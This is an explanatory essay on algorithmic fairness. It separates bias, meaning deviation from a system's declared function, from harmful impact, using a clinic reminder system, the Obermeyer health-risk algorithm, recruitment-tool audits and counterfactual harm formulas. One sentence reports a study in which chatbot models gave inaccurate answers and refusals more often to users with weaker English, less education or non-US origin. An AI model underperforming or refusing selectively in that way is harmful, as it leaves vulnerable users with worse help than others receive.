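# Bias and harmful impact: how a system that works as designed can still harm subgroups

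## Working as designed and causing harm are separate questions

A decision process is the full series of steps, human and automated, that leads from the first information about a person to an outcome for that person. Hiring, lending, policing and running a hospital ward all involve such processes. Software now handles some of the steps in most of them, and a large field of research, usually called algorithmic fairness, studies what goes wrong. People in that field often use "bias" both when a process systematically departs from what it is meant to do and when it hurts people, although either can happen without the other.

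### A reminder system with four possible results

An invented clinic has 1,000 patients due for appointments next month. It used to post each of them a letter, but now a program sends texts instead. The clinic has stated in writing that the program sends one text to the mobile number on a patient's record the day before an appointment. This statement is the program's declared function, which is what the builder or user of a decision process says it does, in words they fix before anyone tests it. Of the 1,000 patients, 950 have a mobile number on record, including 40 with a foreign number, and 50 have no phone.

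| | Some patients end up worse off | No patient ends up worse off |
|---|---|---|
| The process departs from its declared function | Bias with harm: texts to the 40 foreign numbers never go out, and some of those patients miss their appointments | Bias without harm: some patients get their text a day early and come anyway |
| The process keeps to its declared function | Harm without bias: all 950 texts go out on time, and patients without phones miss appointments | Neither: every patient gets a reminder in time |

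Suppose a fault makes a program send reminders for Monday's appointments too early, on Saturday, every week. This harms nobody, and some patients may like it. *Patient and carer perceptions and experiences of technology-facilitated appointment reminders in healthcare* (Rousaki, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that patients tend to prefer a reminder one to two days ahead.

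The opposite happens with the patients who have no phone. The program does exactly what the clinic specified, and 50 people get no reminder. Suppose 5 of them would have missed their appointment when the clinic sent letters, and 15 miss it now. Ten more people then go without care because of a program with no error in it. The comparison with letters matters because a clinic that had never sent reminders could say that the texts took nothing from these patients. Which baseline to use when judging whether someone is "worse off" is a question for theories of harm. Letters harmed some patients too. Rousaki and colleagues cite research from New Zealand in which heavy reliance on post disadvantaged Māori, Pasifika and low-income patients most.

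A real reminder system can fall into more than one cell of the table, because the table sorts effects on people and the same system can affect people differently. *Text message reminders for visit adherence among non-communicable disease patients in Haiti*, a pilot study, surveyed 72 patients who had come to their appointments. Twelve had no access to a phone, so a text could not have reached them however well the system ran. Of the 60 who did have access, 24 still received no text, which might be a deviation (patients mentioned weak signal and trouble charging the phone). Because all 72 came to their appointments, the figures show who missed the reminder but not who was harmed by missing it.

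The clinic has to settle its declared function before the test, because otherwise anyone can remove a bias by rewriting the declaration. In July 2026 GOV.UK Notify, the service through which British public bodies send texts, reported in *Text messages to China* (2026) that some Chinese networks were rejecting its messages. It announced a block on sending to Chinese numbers, then postponed it. Once such a block is in place and the service has told everyone about it, a text that never reaches a phone in China no longer deviates from the service's declared function, but the person holding the phone still doesn't get it. British government guidance on *sending text messages securely* leaves the matter to each service, which may need to check that its supplier can reach foreign numbers "if that's relevant for your service". Whether the clinic's 40 patients are a case of bias or of harm without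 bias therefore depends on what somebody earlier wrote down as the service's purpose.

### The process and the model inside it

Bias is a systematic deviation of a decision process from its declared function. A single text that doesn't arrive because one phone was switched off is not systematic. Harmful impact is a real effect of a decision process that leaves people worse off in a way that matters morally or legally. Many writers use "bias" to mean the unfairness itself, and there is a long-running dispute over the term.

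Both definitions stay close to the work of a group at Umeå University in Sweden. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the described function of the process, and impact as the real consequences of its decisions, or the risk of them, judged by moral or legal norms. It adds that a system that works as intended can also cause harm if its designers gave no thought to reducing the risk. This wording is better than that of the group's later paper, *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026), which in one place describes impact as the harm that deviations may cause. Taken literally, that description would leave the lower left cell of the table empty by definition, and the 50 patients without phones would have suffered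 no impact.

A single component can be biased, such as a filter that drops foreign numbers, but harm cannot be found in one component alone. *Impact based fairness framework for socio-technical decision making* (Brännström, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that an impact exists only if the process harms or benefits someone. That person comes at the end of the process, after the receptionist who typed in the number, the program, the phone network and any relatives who share the phone. Both questions therefore have to be asked about the whole process, even when the part of most interest is a statistical model in the middle.

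The 2026 paper describes a municipality that was considering an AI recruitment tool, which interviews candidates by chat and scores each answer separately. The vendor had tested its most used scoring models and detected no bias by gender or ethnicity. Brännström and colleagues did not dispute that result, but the models were only part of the hiring process. In some cases human assessors did the scoring instead. They read the whole interview, including cues about the person that were not available to the model, and the recruiter could not tell from the screen which scores came from a human. Recruiters also received a ranked list that they could not edit, which made it tempting to accept the list as it stood. Concluding from the vendor's test that the hiring process was fair would be an example of what the literature calls the "framing trap", in which people credit a whole system with a property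 that they checked in only one of its parts.

### What a test can find and what a repair can cure

Suppose an auditor checks the clinic's program for bias by comparing its declared function with the log of sent messages. All 950 patients with phone numbers were texted the day before their appointments, so the program passes. It would still pass if she repeated the test or included more patients, because neither the declared function nor the log includes the 50 patients without phones. To check for harm, she needs to count missed appointments among all 1,000 patients, split by whether they have a phone.

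Researchers can make the same mistake as the auditor. Some of the studies that Rousaki and colleagues reviewed admitted only people who owned a mobile phone or could use text messages. Satisfaction with reminders was high across the literature, but a study of phone owners leaves out the people whom texts cannot reach. The reviewers conclude that it remains unclear whether reminder systems reduce existing inequalities in access to care or reproduce them.

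*Measuring What Matters* (2025), a study of measures used in ethical evaluations of AI systems, distinguishes a system's attributes from hazards and harms. A measure puts a number on an attribute. The attribute may signal a hazard, and the hazard may lead to harm. In the clinic's program, the share of texts delivered is an attribute, and a low share among foreign phone numbers is a hazard. The harm is a diagnosis that comes three months late, which delivery statistics don't measure.

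The two faults also need different fixes. In June 2026 French mobile networks were blocking some texts with the sender name "GOVUK". GOV.UK Notify reported in *Text message delivery to EU mobiles using GOVUK sender ID* (2026) that its providers had made changes so that the texts could get through, and that it had closed the incident. Fixing this deviation was an engineering task, because everyone already agreed on what should happen.

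Compare the recruitment firm in the 2025 Umeå study. Its matching tool adjusts each candidate's score according to how far the candidate lives from the employer. This favours people in cities and industrial regions. Where neighbourhoods differ by income or ethnicity, Brännström and colleagues warn, it could work like redlining, the practice of refusing services to whole districts. The developers had put the rule there on purpose and it ran correctly, so there was nothing to debug. The advice was to drop the rule, or fit it to the type of vacancy, or try out its effects on real or synthetic data first. A feature like this is an unmitigated design choice if its makers could have reduced the risk of harm and did not. (The researchers interviewed no candidates, so they had found a route by which harm could come about and had not counted anyone harmed.)

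The clinic could fix this by posting a letter to the 50 patients or having someone ring a relative. Rousaki and colleagues recommend keeping offline and face-to-face options. Either fix changes what the process is for, but the program can stay as it is. Brännström and colleagues made the general point in 2023 that adding or changing a step can sometimes prevent a harm altogether, whereas a purely statistical approach would only spread it more evenly.

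Nobody has directly counted how much harm is out of reach of tests on the system itself. The closest evidence is probably *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which studies AI incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. It traces the harm to the AI system's capabilities in 1,107 incidents, to people's interaction with the system in 472, and to the system's wider effects on society in 315. About two in five incidents therefore arose outside the system's own capabilities. This is only a rough indication, because a system's output can do harm while matching its specification, people can use a system in ways that depart from its declared function, and the incidents come from databases that depend on press coverage.

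### The statistical terms, with small numbers

Suppose the clinic now buys a model that predicts who will miss an appointment, so that staff can act beforehand. The clinic uses it on 200 patients, 100 from the town and 100 from villages with a poor bus service. The villagers are a subgroup, meaning any set of affected people who share a trait or circumstance, whether or not the law protects it. Patients without phones are another subgroup.

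The base rate is the share of a group that has the trait or outcome in question. Here 20 of the 100 townspeople and 40 of the 100 villagers would miss their appointment, so the base rates are 20% and 40%.

The model flags some patients as likely to miss. A confusion matrix is a table that counts how often such positive and negative decisions are right and wrong, and it is worth drawing up one for each subgroup:

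| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and would miss (true positive) | 12 | 36 |
| Flagged, but would attend (false positive) | 8 | 24 |
| Not flagged, but would miss (false negative) | 8 | 4 |
| Not flagged, and would attend (true negative) | 72 | 36 |

Calibration means that a given score corresponds to the same average outcome in every group. Lecturers at the University of Toronto tell their students that a 7 out of 10 should be a 7 out of 10 "whoever you are". The clinic's model is calibrated. In both groups, 60% of flagged patients would miss their appointments (12 of 20 townspeople and 36 of 60 villagers), as would 10% of unflagged patients. But the model flags 40% of the villagers who would have come (24 of 60), compared with 10% of the townspeople who would have come (8 of 80).

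Whether that hurts anyone depends on what the clinic does with a flag. If the clinic makes a friendly phone call, a false positive takes two minutes of a patient's time. If it gives the same slot to a second patient, reliable villagers will sit in the waiting room or go home unseen. Brännström and colleagues handle this with an impact function, which gives each cell of the confusion matrix a value for a given group of people. Their invented example is a system that helps doctors judge whether a child's injuries come from abuse. Most injuries are accidents, so the base rate is low, and a false positive can mean that a family is wrongly accused.

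A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for another, as cost may stand in for illness. The clinic uses "has a mobile number on record" as a proxy for "can be reached". If 30 of the 950 numbers are out of date, the proxy is wrong for those 30 people. Rousaki and colleagues found many ways this proxy can fail, including lost phones, shared phones and patients running out of credit.

A proxy can also stand in for membership of a subgroup, as postcode may for ethnicity. Suppose 34 of the clinic's 40 foreign numbers belong to people who moved to the country within the past year. A filter on country codes then selects mostly recent migrants, although no field in the database records migration. To catch this, Brännström and colleagues advise keeping subgroup attributes as control data that testers can consult but the decision process does not use. A clinic that has deleted all record of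 who is a recent migrant may have no way to check whether its filter singles them out.

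## Bias as deviation from a stated function

Few people who write about biased software use "bias" to mean deviation from a stated function, and many never define it. In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems that appeared at four leading venues over ten years. They found that 155 (82%) gave no working definition of bias, only a technical measure and a remark that biases can do harm. The percentage is approximate because they screened only the first 250 search results for two of the venues. When papers don't define bias, two research teams that each report reducing it may well have reduced different things.

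### What each definition counts

In statistics, bias is the expected value of an estimate minus the true value:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

"Expected" means the average over many repetitions of the same procedure. Suppose 15% of the clinic's patients miss their appointments, and the clinic estimates this rate every month by texting a questionnaire to a random sample. People who miss appointments also tend to ignore texts, so the estimates average 11%, and the bias is minus 4 percentage points. Pescott and colleagues (2026) define bias more generally as a systematic deviation from the truth.

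This definition applies only when there is a true value to compare an estimate with. A program that only sends texts estimates nothing, so it has no statistical bias even when it drops the foreign numbers. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel out in the average. A model that overstates the risk of a missed appointment by 5 points for each of 100 villagers, and understates it by 5 points for each of 100 townspeople, has no bias across all 200 people.

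In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whom Ghosh and Wilson credit with the first explicit treatment of bias in computer systems, defined bias in moral terms. They called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. This definition would cover the exclusion of the 50 patients without phones, provided that excluding them is unfair. It would not cover a fault that gives every patient the wrong time, because nobody gains at anyone else's expense. It also requires people to decide what is fair before they can say whether a system is biased, so two auditors who agree on every fact about the system can still disagree about whether it is biased.

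Standards bodies define bias more broadly. A 2021 ISO and IEC technical report on bias in AI systems (TR 24027) defines it as any systematic difference in how a system treats some objects, people or groups compared with others. This definition has no moral content and covers a great deal, including a program that sends reminders only to people with appointments. The US standards agency NIST, in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), groups biases by whether they occur in institutions and society, in data and computation, or in human thinking. It adds that all of them can occur without prejudice or any intent to discriminate. NIST's scheme would cover the case of the patients without phones, probably under institutions, but it gives no test for whether a particular feature is biased. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists "unjust" and "inaccurate" performance together, so its definition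 of bias covers both the clinic's software fault and its decision to stop posting letters.

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, come closest to defining bias as deviation from a stated function. For them, bias is deviation from a standard, which can be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. They imagine a self-driving car that learned to drive only in Pittsburgh. It may have no statistical bias relative to how people drive there, but it is statistically biased relative to how people drive across the United States, where its makers intend it to be used.

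People sometimes want a bias in this sense. A developer who worries that a healthcare algorithm will preserve an unjust status quo might train it on data that show the population as it ought to be. The algorithm then departs from a statistical standard to meet a moral one. Critics who can choose any standard can always find another bias, and Danks and London conclude that the bare accusation of bias is "uninformative".

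Three things that could happen at the clinic show how far the definitions come apart:

| | Monday's reminders go out on Saturday | Texts to foreign numbers never go out | Patients without phones get nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | No verdict, nothing is an estimate | No verdict | No verdict |
| Friedman and Nissenbaum | No, nobody loses by it | Yes, if the loss is unfair | Yes, if the loss is unfair |
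| ISO/IEC | Yes, Monday's patients get different treatment | Yes | Yes |
| Danks and London | Yes, by the clinic's specification | Yes, by the clinic's specification | No by the specification, yes by a standard of equal access |
| Declared function | Yes | Yes | No |

Using the declared function means picking one of Danks and London's standards, the one the builder or user has committed to, and keeping to it. People who disagree about justice can then run the same test and get the same answer. However, the definition doesn't cover the patients without phones, so their case has to be classified as harm.

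### How the Umeå definitions changed

In 2023, Brännström and colleagues at Umeå wrote that the field generally expresses biases as deviations from truth, and they criticized the growing gap between this view of bias and its fairness formulas, of which researchers had documented more than 20. They used "impact" for any effect with a moral value, including benefits. Truth is a poor standard for hiring because, as they noted, there is no simple true answer to whether an applicant fits a job. By 2025 the group was instead measuring bias against the described function of the process, which at least exists in a document or in someone's account of the work.

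The 2026 paper describes impact as the harm that deviations may cause, but a few paragraphs later Brännström and colleagues define it as the consequences of decisions, with no mention of deviations. They add that if tracing a bias forward and a harm backward leads to the same point, the bias may be a contributing cause. If a bias only *may* contribute, then some harms have other causes, which again leaves room for harm from a system that works as intended. The 2026 paper no longer includes the sentence that said so outright in 2025.

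They also restrict themselves in 2026 to unintended harms. This does not rule out harm by design, because the makers of a rule can intend the rule without intending its effects on people. The narrow wording is probably a careless summary rather than a change of mind, since they criticise a vendor in the same paper whose tool works exactly as the vendor says.

A bigger difficulty is that "described", "intended" and "declared" mean different things. At the recruitment firm in the 2025 study, the recruiters mostly saw the matching tool as a search tool, while the developers mostly saw it as a ranking tool. The recruiters also did not know that the tool ignored their own job description whenever the client had supplied one. Brännström and colleagues call this an "opacity bias" because it runs against what users expect, but it may not deviate from the developers' description of the tool.

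The rule that adjusts scores by distance from the employer is a similar case. It is deliberate, so by the researchers' own definition it is not a bias, yet they recommend changing it to avoid "unjustified forms of localization bias". Even after defining bias as deviation, people find it hard to stop using the word to mean unfairness.

### An algorithm that was accurate about cost and wrong about illness

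American health systems run care-management programmes that pay for things like dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so they use software to score patients by risk. By industry estimates, such tools cover roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's inputs and scores, the quantity it predicts, and the patients' later medical records, which outsiders rarely get to see.

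The data covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Of these, 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White, and all had insurance. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to score each patient for the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their own doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

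The quantity that the algorithm predicts is total medical spending. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore tested its calibration against two outcomes, spending and illness. For a score R and an outcome Y, calibration (the same average outcome at the same score) means that

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

| Average outcome at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
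| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm is nearly unbiased as a predictor of cost, with gaps of 3 to 4% between Black and White patients at equal scores, but it is badly biased as a predictor of illness. At the score that triggers automatic identification, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients were sicker at equal scores. Their diabetes was more severe, by enough to imply a 30% difference in mortality.

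Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients cost less than equally ill White patients, by an average of $1,801 a year when the number of chronic conditions was held constant. Obermeyer and colleagues could not say exactly why, but they pointed to research on the barriers that poor patients face even when insured, and on discrimination and mistrust in the relationship between Black patients and the health system. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to have the same costs and receive the same score. The researchers wrote that "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

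To see how this affected the programme, they simulated a different selection. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known figure, but the swaps use illnesses that the patients turned out to have, which no scoring tool can know beforehand.

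The relabelling experiment gives a better idea of what a real tool could achieve. The researchers trained three new models in the same way on two thirds of the data, again without race, and tested them on the remaining third. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Among the top 3% of scores, 14.1% of patients were Black under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model was somewhat less accurate at identifying high-cost patients, as its top-scoring patients accounted for 12.1% of all spending, compared with 16.5% for the total-cost model.

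Doctors could have corrected the scores but mostly did not. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each score band would have given 18.3%, and the difference between the two figures could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted conditions within each band would have given 26.9%.

Obermeyer and colleagues also took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data on about 3.7 million patients and found the same pattern. Together they tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores fell by 84%. It is harder to find out what happened in hospitals afterwards. The researchers' article did not name the algorithm or its developer. For *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Scientific American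 asked eight of the top US health insurers about the findings, and all declined to comment.

### One algorithm, three functions

If the algorithm's declared function is to predict next year's medical costs, it has almost no racial bias, and better modelling might close the small gap that remains. This would be a normal function to declare. Obermeyer and colleagues note that the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, and that saving money was at least part of the programme's goal.

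If the stated function is to predict health needs, the same software counts as biased, because it deviates from that function by systematically underrating Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues chose this standard because they took the algorithm's stated goal to be predicting complex health needs. Since they did not name the developer, readers cannot check that goal against a contract or brochure.

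The programme exists to help people, so a third candidate is finding the patients who would benefit most from it. A patient's benefit is the difference between how she would do in the programme and how she would do outside it, and nobody observes both. Health systems therefore assume that the neediest patients benefit most, which can be wrong. A very sick patient with a good specialist team may gain nothing from another nurse, while a less sick patient who keeps ending up in the emergency room may gain a lot.

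The study did not measure individual benefit, so we don't know whether the algorithm was biased relative to this function. Care-management programmes work mainly by preventing the acute crises that lead to expensive treatment, and a larger share of the spending on Black patients went to emergency visits and dialysis. If anything, this suggests that the algorithm missed people who would have benefited. A randomised trial of enrolment could settle the question.

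The rival definitions also require someone to decide which patients count as alike. The ISO/IEC wording, for example, depends on this decision because two patients with the same score get the same treatment, but two patients with the same illnesses do not.

### Who gets to choose the function

Whether a system counts as biased therefore seems to depend on who states its function. If a developer declares only that the software "predicts next year's claims", it does not count as biased as long as it predicts them accurately, even if it ranks very sick patients too low. A critic who judges the same software by whether it "improves health fairly" can call any bad result a deviation, which removes the distinction between bias and harm. Similarly, the clinic's failure to remind its 50 patients without phones would count as bias if the clinic declared that its program "makes sure that every patient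 gets a reminder".

Convenient declarations do occur in practice. The vendor of the recruitment tool in the 2026 study declared that the tool was solely a support for recruiters and made no hiring decisions itself. Brännström and colleagues observe that this promotes human oversight and, intentionally or not, also defers responsibility. In their view it cannot fully absolve a vendor that supplies the information on which recruiters decide. They suggest that vendors write a more precise intended use, in which they accept responsibility for specific parts of the decision. (Brännström co-owns the auditing firm that carried out the assessment for a fee, so he has some interest in showing that such audits turn things up.)

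One reply to the objection is that people should settle the system's function before testing and then judge bias separately for the model, the task it serves, and the programme as a whole. But settling the function early doesn't stop a developer from defining it narrowly from the start, which any well-advised developer will do.

Judging a system at every level reveals more than judging the algorithm alone. The hospital used predicted cost to find patients for its complex-needs programme and had little other use for the forecast. It can therefore state finding those patients as its own function, and the process fails at that function, whatever function the developer stated. Danks and London call this interpretation bias, a mismatch between the information an algorithm produces and the information its user requires. Moving up a level always relies on assumptions that can be tested, here that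 cost tracks need and that need tracks benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues showed that cost tracks need differently for Black and White patients.

A stated function is useful only if people can say beforehand what would count as failing to perform it. "Ranks patients by how many chronic conditions will be active next year" meets that condition, but "Improves health fairly" does not until someone supplies a measure, which narrows the function. Even counting conditions involves a choice, since it gives an underactive thyroid the same weight as kidney failure. Obermeyer and colleagues guarded against this by also checking laboratory results, and in their data the measures agreed. When measures disagree, the verdict may depend on which one is used, so it is better to choose the measure before seeing the results.

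Some broad declarations are testable. A clinic could declare that no patient will be worse off with texts than with letters, and every harm relative to that baseline would then also be a bias. This is less of a problem than it looks, because people can hold the clinic to a promise it made. It is a problem when critics write the promise for the clinic and then report a deviation from it. Their complaint may be a good one, but it is about harm, or about what the clinic should have promised.

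The reply has a gap that careful wording cannot close, because nobody has to declare a useful function. A hospital could state that its process "identifies patients above the 97th percentile of the score", and the process would perform that function perfectly. The question of harm would remain, because the patients below the cut-off are just as ill whatever function the hospital declares. So in principle a developer gains little by defining bias away.

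In practice, a developer may gain quite a lot from a finding of no bias. Danks and London point out that "bias" usually has a negative connotation. A buyer who reads "no bias found" is therefore likely to conclude that the system is safe to use. The simplest protection is to name the function every time. It is accurate to say that the algorithm Obermeyer and colleagues studied had "almost no racial bias in predicting cost", but omitting "in predicting cost" makes the claim misleading.

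## What makes an effect on a subgroup a harm

The patients below a hospital's cut-off may be very ill, but that alone doesn't show that the hospital harmed them, because people can be badly off for reasons unrelated to any decision about them. Calling an effect a harm requires comparing a person's situation with what it would otherwise have been.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. On this account, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. By this test, the clinic's switch from letters to texts harmed the ten extra patients who now miss their appointments.

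### The choice of baseline

Most decision tools replace an earlier way of making the decision, and whether they harm anyone depends on what we compare them with. Suppose a hospital uses software to look for tumours in brain scans. Among 100 patients from one subgroup who have a tumour, the hospital's doctors used to miss 20. The software misses 12, and a version trained on more scans from this subgroup would miss 6. The software leaves the subgroup better off by 8 patients compared with the doctors, but worse off by 6 compared with the version the hospital could have had.

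The totals also don't show who gains and who loses. Suppose the doctors would have found 5 of the 12 tumours that the software misses. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, imagine a dispute between the hospital and the family of such a patient, who has died. Both sides agree that a human would probably have found the tumour. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy overall, so the family should compare the death only with what could have happened under that policy.

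The hospital may well be right to use the software. This is a reason to accept the harm to the 5 patients, but it doesn't show that they weren't harmed.

Some researchers measure harm against how a person would do without the system. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies tools that give an expert a shortlist of possible answers. It counts an expert's mistake as harm only if the expert would have been right without the tool. The user sets a limit on average harm, and the method searches for settings that stay below it.

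In *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, the philosopher Frej Klem Thomsen sets a stricter standard, under which a system causes harm if any available alternative would do better. He counts a human decision-maker as an alternative, just like a differently trained model. He concludes that a system does not harm a subgroup through its errors if nobody could reduce those errors by any means. This rules out comparisons with an ideal process that nobody can build. A hospital can still compare the system with both the process the system replaced and the best process the hospital could have had, and there is little excuse for publishing only the more flattering comparison.

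If we compare an outcome with the best alternative, every failure to help someone looks like a harm. In an example that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but few people would say that Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues therefore add a default utility, a level of well-being that a person must fall below for an effect to count as harm. A waiter who gets no tip falls below what he could expect in America, but not in a country without tipping. They give no general method for choosing the default, and they consider it an advantage that people have to argue about it openly. On this view, the clinic's patients had reason to expect a reminder because the clinic usually posted letters.

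The simple comparison also goes wrong when one injury prevents a worse one. Beckers and his co-authors describe a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead and will hit it in 8 seconds. Its makers allow a driver 10 seconds to take over, so instead of alerting its driver, Bob, the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob would have been hurt worse if the car had done nothing, so the simple comparison finds no harm. Beckers and his co-authors conclude that the car did harm Bob, but that the manufacturer can defend the choice if doing nothing was the only alternative. Bob says he could have swerved to safety if the car had alerted him. If he is right, this defence fails, and the disagreement is about which options the manufacturer should have given the car.

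### A formula for counterfactual harm

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into a formula. For outcomes that one can list, such as recovery and death, it reads:

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| h | the harm that the action did to this person |
| a | the action that the decision-maker took |
| ā | the default action, which serves as the baseline |
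| x | the circumstances that the action could not influence, such as medical history |
| y | the outcome that occurred |
| y* | an outcome that might have occurred under the default action |
| P(Y_ā = y* \| a, x, y) | the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given everything that did happen |
| U | how good a combination of action, circumstances and outcome is for the person |
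| max{0, …} | the difference in U if the person would have been better off under the default, and zero otherwise |
| Σ | the sum over all possible outcomes y* |

The paper's example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive, so survival statistics cannot distinguish the two treatments.

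To apply the formula, let U be 1 for survival and 0 for death, and let the default be no treatment. A patient who dies from treatment 2 had a 50% chance of surviving without it, so the harm to her is 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5. Treatment 2 kills one patient in five, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per patient. The expected harm of treatment 1 is zero, because it kills nobody who would otherwise have lived. Richens and his co-authors say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1 for this reason.

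They define benefit the same way, with the difference reversed, and prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the overall change in expected utility. In the brain scan example, the software finds 13 tumours the doctors would have missed and misses 5 they would have found. The net gain is 13 − 5 = 8, but an evaluation that reports only this figure omits the 5 missed tumours.

The probability is hard to estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same patient without the treatment. The estimate has to come from a causal model, and a wrong model gives a wrong estimate. The hospital can easily approximate the missing comparison by asking doctors to read the same scans again without the software. It is harder for a lender to find out how a rejected applicant would have fared with the loan.

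Beckers et al. object to the default action itself. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than her illness. If following the guidelines is the default, then a and ā are the same action and the formula gives zero, although the drug plainly harmed her. The objection matters for any system that works as designed, because if the default is "follow the specification", the formula will never count a system that meets its specification as harming anyone.

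### Harms and wrongs

Most papers on algorithmic harm never define it. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) found that most papers that define harm borrow from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, who defined it as a setback to an interest, meaning anything in which a person has a stake. Feinberg distinguished a harm from a wrong, which is unjust treatment that nobody can morally defend, but many of the papers that borrow from him drop the distinction.

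A harm need not be a wrong. If a company has to cut jobs, an automated system may justifiably select a particular employee for layoff. Losing the job harms her, but nobody has treated her unjustly. Similarly, when software calculates the best radiation dose for a cancer patient, the treatment damages the patient's body without wronging him.

Wrongs without harm are rarer. Diberardino and colleagues adapt a case in which a job seeker applies to two companies. The first company's algorithm rejects her because she belongs to a protected group. The second offers her a job, which she gladly takes. She would have turned the first company down anyway, so although it wronged her, it left her no worse off.

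They apply the distinction to the care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and his team studied, and claim that it wronged White patients as well as Black ones because it treated all of them unjustly, even where they gained from it. This seems to go too far. Someone who is moved forward in an unfair queue has received an undeserved advantage, and it is hard to see what complaint she could make on her own behalf.

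The layoff is still a harmful impact, even if the company was right. The rejected job seeker suffered no harmful impact, so a count of harms would not include her, though a test for discrimination might. The distinction also matters because a wrong usually creates a duty to make amends, while a harm alone may not. Diberardino and her co-authors worry that writers who call everything a harm understate what companies owe to the people they have treated unjustly.

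### Allocation, representation and quality of service

In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2023) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and sorted the harms they found into five types. One type concerns relations between people, and another concerns effects on society at large. The other three come up most often in research on subgroups.

Harms of allocation occur when a system withholds opportunities, resources or information from a group, in areas such as housing, jobs, credit and health care. For example, Black patients missed out on places in the care-management programme. These harms fit the counterfactual account best, because one can usually say who would have received what under another rule.

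Harms of representation occur when a system's portrayal of a group demeans, stereotypes or erases it. Shelby and colleagues cite a 2013 study which found that online adverts with the word "arrest" appeared more often in searches for first names associated with Black people. They also mention image searches for "unprofessional hairstyles" that mostly returned pictures of Black women. It is harder to say how much one such search makes a person worse off. Feinberg would have counted some of these experiences as hurts or offences, which are unpleasant but become harms only when they set back an interest. A harm of representation becomes one of allocation when, for example, an employer sees "arrest" next to an applicant's name and rejects the application.

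Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some groups, as when speech recognition fails more often for people with certain accents. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026) reports that three leading chatbot models, tested on two sets of factual questions, gave inaccurate answers and refusals more often to users who had weaker English, had less education or came from outside the United States. The baseline matters here too, because a user who gets a worse answer than her neighbour may still be better off than with no chatbot, unless she acts on a false answer or would otherwise have asked someone who knew.

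### Harm that seems only to change hands

In indirect discrimination, a rule that never mentions a group still disadvantages its members in a morally bad way. Thomsen argues that such a rule is bad when, and because, it causes harm. He then raises the "Musical chairs" objection to his own view.

Suppose a university uses software to rank several hundred applicants for 100 places by expected academic performance, and the software underrates applicants from a minority. Retraining it would give some of them places, but each would displace another applicant, so the number of rejections would stay the same. The software therefore seems to distribute harm without causing any, yet many people would still call it discriminatory. If they are right, something other than harm must explain why it is bad.

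Thomsen replies that equal numbers of rejections need not do equal amounts of harm. A rejected applicant whose parents have money and contacts can find another way into a profession, while an applicant without them may not. Groups that have suffered discrimination tend to have less to fall back on, so shifting rejections towards them increases the total harm. The pattern itself can also cause harm. Once people know that a system treats a group worse, members of the group who never applied may feel humiliated or stop trusting the institution, and others may take the pattern as support for their prejudices.

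This answers the objection only when certain facts hold. If the rejected minority applicants lose no more than anyone else would have, and nobody ever notices the pattern, then anyone who still objects to the software needs another reason, such as disrespect, inequality or a wrong in Feinberg's sense. Thomsen accepts that there may be such reasons, though he doubts the main candidates.

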